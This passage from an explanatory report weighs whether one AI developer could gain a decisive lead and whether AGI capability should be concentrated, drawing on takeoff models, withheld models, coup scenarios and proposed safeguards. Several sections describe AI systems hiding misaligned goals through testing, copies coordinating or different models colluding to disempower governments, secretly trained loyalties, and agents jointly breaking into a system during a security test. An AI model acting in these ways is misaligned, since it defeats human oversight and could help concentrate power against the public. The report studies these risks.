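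| Length of task | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Leader's successes | Follower's successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 89% | 941 | 89 | 10.6 |
| 8 hours | 67% | 50% | 667 | 50 | 13.3 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 33% | 500 | 33 | 15 |
| 64 hours | 20% | 11% | 200 | 11 | 18 |

For very short tasks, the leader gets about ten times as much done as the rival, nearly all because it has more chips. For very long tasks, this approaches 20 times as much, and it would be higher if success rates fell more steeply as tasks got longer. If the rival had as many chips, the same lag would give the leader at most twice as many successes.

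The follower could narrow the gap by splitting long tasks into shorter ones or by concentrating its attempts on the few tasks that matter most. A shortage of chips would matter little to a president seeking advice on one crisis, but much more to a government trying to check all its software for flaws before an enemy found them.

### Whether a lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He thinks such a lead is more likely the shorter the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival starts, but rivals will have time to catch up if it lasts decades.

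Bostrom describes the speed with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. Once the AI does most of this work itself, each improvement increases optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays the same, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it rises in step with ability, growth is only linear.

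The formula for time horizons shows why a shorter doubling time would help the leader. Suppose the lag remains four months:

| Doubling time | Leader's time horizon compared with follower's |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | About 256 times |

If AI progress speeds up, a lead that matters little today could become overwhelming even if it lasts no longer. But by then the follower would also have AI systems doing research, so the lead might get shorter.

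In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Yudkowsky thought that a small project might find a few crucial insights, after which its AI could rewrite itself and leave everyone else behind. He pointed out that fairly small changes to ape brains had enormously increased what humans could do. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small improvements, which companies copy and trade. He added that farming and industry had both sped up growth enormously, and neither had let one small group take over the world.

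Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about the AI that followed. As Hanson expected, progress has needed huge investment and many separate improvements, and several companies have stayed close in capability. But a single general method has produced skill in many fields at once, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than one in which programmers supply knowledge field by field. This evidence doesn't show what would happen once AI did most of the research on AI.

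Drexler takes a third position, that AI could speed up AI research through a large collection of coordinated tools, each doing one part of the work, without any single system rewriting itself. This would make it less likely that one AI would suddenly escape everyone's control. But a company could still gain a decisive lead if it owned the best version of every tool and refused to sell them.

### Whether AI is already widening the lead

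Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced programming or research skills for internal use, mainly because selling such a model would help competitors and the chips would be worth more if used for research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. Others countered that companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and can't do so without showing investors growing sales.

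Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so they may not be typical. The researchers at leading AI companies were less sceptical about explosive growth than the academics were.

Some signs in 2026 suggest that the leader is pulling away. scaling01 found that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 14 for OpenAI's and Moonshot's. AI helping Anthropic's researchers could explain the faster gains, but so could larger models and more chips. The 25-point figure also depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, and without it Anthropic's rate was 18.

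However, Epoch AI judged in April that the leaders' gains from using their own AI for research were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing". It expected that to change within a few years. AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, so having more ideas or faster programmers helps only until the chips are fully occupied. Rivals also have access to useful research tools. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run faster on graphics chips, and anybody with enough hardware can run K3.

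A strong feedback loop at the leading companies should also make followers fall further behind. Open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, a small increase. But that comparison leaves out any models the leaders did not release.

### Models that companies hold back

Several companies limited access to their most powerful models in 2026. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month.

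These restrictions are evidence that the capability won't spread quickly. A rival can't rent a restricted model or collect its answers for distillation, and the usual measures of how far rivals lag may leave such a model out. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. It warned that the past record of open-weight models doesn't show whether they will make the same jumps.

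Restricting access to a model also hides how long a developer's lead has lasted. Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the launch. An outsider who counted from the launch would have underestimated Anthropic's lead, unless its rivals were holding back models for just as long.

However, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar general ability, to the public 63 days after it launched Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, and scaling01 estimates 161 for Mythos Preview. Extra safety training probably made Fable 5 less useful for hacking, so the restriction lasted longer for the skill that worried Anthropic most. Three companies each had a model they thought worth restricting, which also makes it less likely that any of those models had no equal.

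Companies can also sell a model while making it harder to copy. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October and that developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. These measures and the shortage of chips could increase the lag of Chinese models to an estimated nine months. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by only three months, but Moonshot had probably trained it before the new measures could have much effect.

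### Whether cheaper models can combine to match the best

Andrew Trask, who leads the open-source organisation OpenMined, argued in June 2026 that combinations of cheaper models can match the best single model. If he is right, a company that withheld its best model would have a much smaller advantage than comparing models one to one suggests.

A rival could plausibly get the same results from a cheaper model by making more attempts. AISI calculated that a long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one attempt with Opus would buy 71 with DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's model had a 2% chance of success each time and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 76% of the time. A hacker can usually tell which attempt worked, and so can a mathematician with a program that checks proofs.

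But attempts are rarely independent, even when they come from different models. If DeepSeek's model always stalled at the same step, the other 70 attempts would be wasted. Combining answers is also less useful when nobody can tell which is right. For example, the majority vote of Kohli's nine judges barely beat the best single judge.

The leader can also combine models, as Microsoft did in its diagnostic program, and would presumably get better results from stronger ones. A company with the best model could use it to direct thousands of cheaper ones, including its rivals' open-weight models. Rivals could copy the program that coordinates the models, but they would have to run it with a weaker model directing the others.

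## The case for and against keeping such capability in few hands

By late 2026 several companies had models of similar ability, and the best open-weight model trailed them by about three months. Suppose one operator nevertheless gets far ahead, with a system expert in most fields, enough chips to run it and the access it needs. Because the technology can help design weapons, it may seem safer with one careful owner than with many careless ones. But a single owner could also use it against everyone else, and how dangerous that is depends on who the owner is and whether the system obeys them.

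### A company, a government or the system itself

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects people to need AI for protection against other people's AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. At present a government can choose between several suppliers. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead might soon have a system that no rival's system could defend against. The army and police would then have to buy protection against that company from the company itself. Cotra writes that the company could either sell the government a system that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, or keep its best system to itself and develop weapons that threatened the American armed forces.

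An AI company could also gain power through its prices. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a firm that has cut its workforce and rebuilt its operations around AI. The firm can't easily go back, so the AI supplier can raise prices and take much of the firm's profit, which economists call the hold-up problem. Carvalho thinks the American AI industry could put similar pressure on whole countries by withdrawing AI labour, as a union does in a strike.

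Governments have an obvious reason to keep such capability out of the hands of a few people. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes through the leaders of AI companies account for only about 8%, mainly because the home government would probably notice such a company's growing power and could block it. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. These numbers rest on gut estimates, but there is a good reason for ranking governments above companies.

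A government is a much weaker check on a company if the two are partners. Carvalho describes how they might merge without anyone planning it. A government that fears falling behind China first exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. It then helps pay for their data centres and favours the few companies most likely to win. Because foreign spies want the weights, it also takes charge of the companies' security. By then the AI may be designing weapons, and the government wants those under its own control.

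The third possible holder is the system itself. For that to happen, training would have to leave it with a lasting tendency to pursue some result that its operator doesn't want, and that tendency would have to stay hidden in tests and survive further training. More computing power, more money or less supervision would also have to help it achieve that result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that none of this requires consciousness or hostility, or implies that every capable AI must seek power.

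The system's copies would also have to coordinate, since one copy can do little if another reports it. Copies of one model share their weights, so a harmful tendency in one is probably present in all of them, including any that the operator has assigned to watch the others. But they have different instructions and see different facts, so they would need to exchange messages or predict what the others would do. In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face during a security test, which is evidence that many agents can act together, though not that they share a lasting aim. Cotra thinks even different models might cooperate. For example, if the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces both had aims that conflicted with their governments', they might help each other disempower both governments.

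Alignment research aims to make an AI reliably do what people intend. Success would prevent the AI from holding power in its own right, but it could make a company or government that controls the AI more dangerous, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey an order to seize power.

### What one project might do better

One argument for keeping such capability in few hands is that it could help people make weapons. If an AI can help its user design a new virus, every additional project building such an AI adds another chance that somebody will misuse it or build a version that nobody can control. If each project independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, ten projects would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one.

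| Number of projects | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

The table assumes that each project carries the same risk however many projects there are. Five companies might each take more risks than a single project would because they are racing, or fewer because their rivals would expose carelessness. If they used similar methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one disaster would be lower than 23%.

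Dangerous capability can also spread by theft. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this risk in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and closer help from the government, but it would also be a bigger prize, so attackers might try harder and start sooner. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, increase with a project's size, so a large enough project could have more of them than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would do more to protect the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

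Inspection should be easier too. Inspectors who wanted to know how many instances were working on viruses would have to read the records of one operator instead of 50. But they would need that operator's cooperation, and there would be fewer outsiders who had built a similar system for them to learn from.

A single project would also have less reason to rush. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. Merging the Western companies would end the race between them, and pooling their chips might increase their lead over China. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the lead would grow much, because China might respond by pooling its own chips or blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A large public project would probably be more bureaucratic, and politicians who had justified it as a race against China would find it hard to pause.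 Competition also has some safety benefits, because it gives companies a reason to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. Regulation could restrain the worst of the racing without a merger.

The last argument for keeping this capability in few hands is economies of scale. Governments can promise to buy chips years ahead, commission power stations and waive planning rules, so a state-backed project could train larger models than any company. This would be a benefit only if the project used its lead well.

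### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Members would ban training the most advanced models outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it is worth it if the project is then far enough ahead to stop for a few months at the most dangerous moments.

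The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because the chip industry depends on them. Voting power would depend on equity, but companies that bought equity would have no vote.

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the rules | 10% |
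| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to train into the model or whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision.

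Votes would matter little if the United States could take over the data centres, so MacAskill adds physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have a switch to shut them down. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could use them unless six agreed.

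Both checks weaken once the model is in use. Chips normally need the decrypted weights in memory to run a model, so a government whose soldiers controlled the building might be able to copy them. The switches may become hard to use. Sienicki and Sienicki write of AI in general that when hospitals, banks and communications depend on a system, turning it off causes serious harm, and people may hesitate to do it even if they have the right. A founder might harm its own hospitals if it carried out a threat to shut down the project's data centres.

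Hadshar and Davidson raise a more general doubt about such checks. A company with rivals has to offer good service to survive, but a single project would serve the public only because its rules required it, and it could ignore them if it had enormous power.

MacAskill tentatively prefers his plan to three alternatives. A purely American project would put fewer limits on one country's leader, regulated private companies would be more likely to race, and a United Nations project would be harder to agree on and would give more influence to authoritarian states. His main worries are poor decisions, bureaucracy and the concentration of power. The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

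Others would skip lesser measures and nationalise the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that major new technologies always prompt calls for central control. Nationalisation would address the danger from company owners by giving their power to the head of government, but the head of government is the greater danger by nonplus's estimates.

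### A ruler who needs nobody

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and people can refuse. Carvalho explains much of the history of democracy this way. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories. They also had an interest in schools and hospitals, because they needed skilled and healthy workers. Even brutal feudal lords depended on peasants for food. If AI and robots did all this work, a ruling group would lose its material reason to care how everyone else lived. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

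There is some evidence that rulers will use AI to protect themselves. Research that Carvalho cites found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial recognition technology, and that the purchases helped suppress further unrest. These systems are much less capable than the ones in his scenario, and people still had to make the arrests.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a state. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system that the government then deploys throughout the army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to an AI that is superhuman at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

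Each of these reduces the number of people who have to join the plot. If each participant has a 1% chance of warning somebody, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about a 90% chance. Instances of an AI could also warn people if their developer had trained them to, but the plotters would try to stop them. Removing people who might object would also remove people who might notice that the AI had aims of its own.

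AI could probably replace officials long before it replaced soldiers, because officials mostly read and write, while much of a soldier's work is physical. That alone would make repression much easier. The East German secret police had about 90,000 staff in 1989 to watch about 16 million people. In the middle case worked out earlier, Colossus 2 could run about 10 million instances, more than one for every two East Germans. A ruler would still need loyal troops, but could identify disloyal ones much sooner.

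According to Hadshar and Davidson, a single project would make a coup easier. No other Western developer would have a comparable system, and the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best system. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty. The project would also work closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup.

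Having several suppliers wouldn't solve the whole problem. Carvalho points out that AI can end the ruling group's dependence on workers no matter how many companies sell it. A ruler could buy obedient AI officials from any of five companies, unless all five refused.

### One flaw, one theft and no equal for comparison

If every hospital, bank and ministry used one system, an attacker who found a single flaw could use it against all of them. A thief who copied the weights would have a system as good as the best in the world. With several systems of similar quality, a flaw in one would affect only its users, and the victims of a theft could defend themselves with the others.

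In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam argues against keeping such capability in few hands. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and thinks people from such countries tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. He wants developers to use one another's models to check their own. An operator whose system had no equal would have no comparable outside model to check it with. It would also be hard to tell whether the system was giving poor advice on purpose, because no other system could give good enough advice for comparison.

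Naam compares AI to the printing press. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that presses needed full control because printing could spread serious evils. Luther's supporters later used them to break the Church's monopoly. The comparison is a good warning about the motives of people who want control, but a printing press can't design a virus. Naam accepts that the nature of the technology matters, and would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. He expects more computer systems to be broken into in the near future because attackers adapt faster, though he thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage. Biology may favour attackers for longer, because a new vaccine takes months to develop and make, while a company can send out a software repair in hours.

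Wider access to the models might not spread power, either. During the internet boom of the 1990s, investors expected Cisco, which made network equipment, to become enormously profitable, but Google, Facebook and Amazon benefited most. Carvalho thinks something similar could happen with AI. If good models became cheap, power might go to the companies that owned the most popular applications and could add millions of AI workers without hiring anyone. He expects this would reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

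Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain, but they think nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Their judgement depends heavily on the alternative, because several well-regulated companies would be much safer than several that ignored every warning to finish first.

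### Whether intelligence brings power

Timothy Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, doubts that a superior AI would bring its holder so much power. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published by Understanding AI in late 2023, he argued that people had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. A chess program has the rules and the full position, so more computing power lets it look further ahead. Most important work also requires knowledge, and knowing French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. A physics student who has reached the limits of the field after 20 textbooks learns little from another 180. Rocket companies know the most about rockets, and armies and their suppliers the most about weapons. Lee therefore expects many AI systems with different strengths, none of them able to take over the world.

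Lee also stresses trial and error. Edison tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament, and thinking harder wouldn't have spared him all the trials. Bostrom, whom Lee interviewed, replied that a more intelligent designer might choose a design that works even if some measurements are slightly wrong, as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. His reply is a reason to expect fewer trials, but not to expect none.

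Since Lee wrote, single general models have become good at law, medicine and programming, which weakens his prediction that different fields would need different systems. Getting access to private knowledge is still a serious obstacle for a company or a rogue AI, as he argued, but much less of one for a government. Lee says that armies are unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI, but a head of government can order the army to share it with an AI that the government controls.

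In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose confining AI to a few hands, because this concentrates power and makes society more fragile. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to rearrange the work around it. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. People can limit that power with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and narrow permissions, even if the system is very capable.

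They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In 2026 the best AI systems were about as good as the best people at forecasting, which fits the first prediction so far. The persuasion experiments don't really test the second, since people who change their minds about a policy or give a few pence to charity are hardly acting against their own interests.

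However, a few organisations could adopt AI very quickly even if the wider economy adopts it slowly. A coup might need only an army, a police force and a communications ministry to use AI, and their leaders can order staff to adopt it. Competition could also push people to loosen the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Cotra expects every country's armed forces to end up wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI, and a general who insisted on checking each decision might lose to one who didn't.

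Sienicki and Sienicki agree with the sceptics that intelligence alone is not enough, but add that a system of fairly limited ability can have enormous influence if it runs something vital. An organisation may keep the legal right to withdraw the system's permissions but lose the staff and equipment it would need to manage without it. Permissions therefore give people real control over an AI system only while they can still manage without it.

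### Middle courses

Several arrangements fall between one unchecked owner and unlimited spread. Each prevents a different harm.

| Safeguard | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves | In force by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Nobody notices a secret loyalty or a hidden capability | Auditors find a fault but can't make anyone correct it | A voluntary American accord, with audits under company boards |
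| Shared access | One group has sole use of the best system | Criminals can use it too | No general duty; companies chose who could use restricted models |
| Several independent providers | One supplier can hold its customers to ransom | Providers race and neglect safety | In practice, through competition |
| Limits on military and police use | A ruler uses AI to repress citizens | A ruler changes or ignores the limits | Partly, in the European Union |

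To find a secret loyalty, auditors would need the model, its training records, permission to test it in situations its developer hadn't prepared for, and somebody to report to. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Such an audit might catch a disloyal engineer, but it is a poor defence against a chief executive who has the board's support.

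Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would stop a company from keeping a superior system for itself, but it would have forced Anthropic either to offer Mythos Preview to everyone, including hackers, or to stop using it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour sharing such capabilities among several independent bodies. For example, a legislature, a court and a rival company's security team could each have access to a model that was too dangerous to sell to the public. This would prevent one group from being the only user, at much less risk than a public sale, provided that group didn't also choose who got access.

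Cotra's other proposal is to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone to train them differently in secret. Such a model should refuse to help with an illegal coup, but it might still help a leader who had first changed the law. Both of her proposals would still need outside auditors to check that companies complied.

Keeping several companies similarly capable would give a government other suppliers to turn to and let it use each company's models to check the others'. Cotra thinks this would be hard to engineer precisely. A company whose rivals are close behind also has less time to make sure that its system does what people intend. A single project would have more time for safety, but fewer people who could expose misconduct.

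Limits on use apply when someone turns an AI's abilities into force. A law could forbid using AI to identify protesters, or require a person to approve every arrest. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. But the Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where a coup would be most likely to start.

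Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer warned against a "handover" of society to AI. US Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A ban would prevent companies, governments or the AI itself from controlling such a system, but only while every country able to build one complied.
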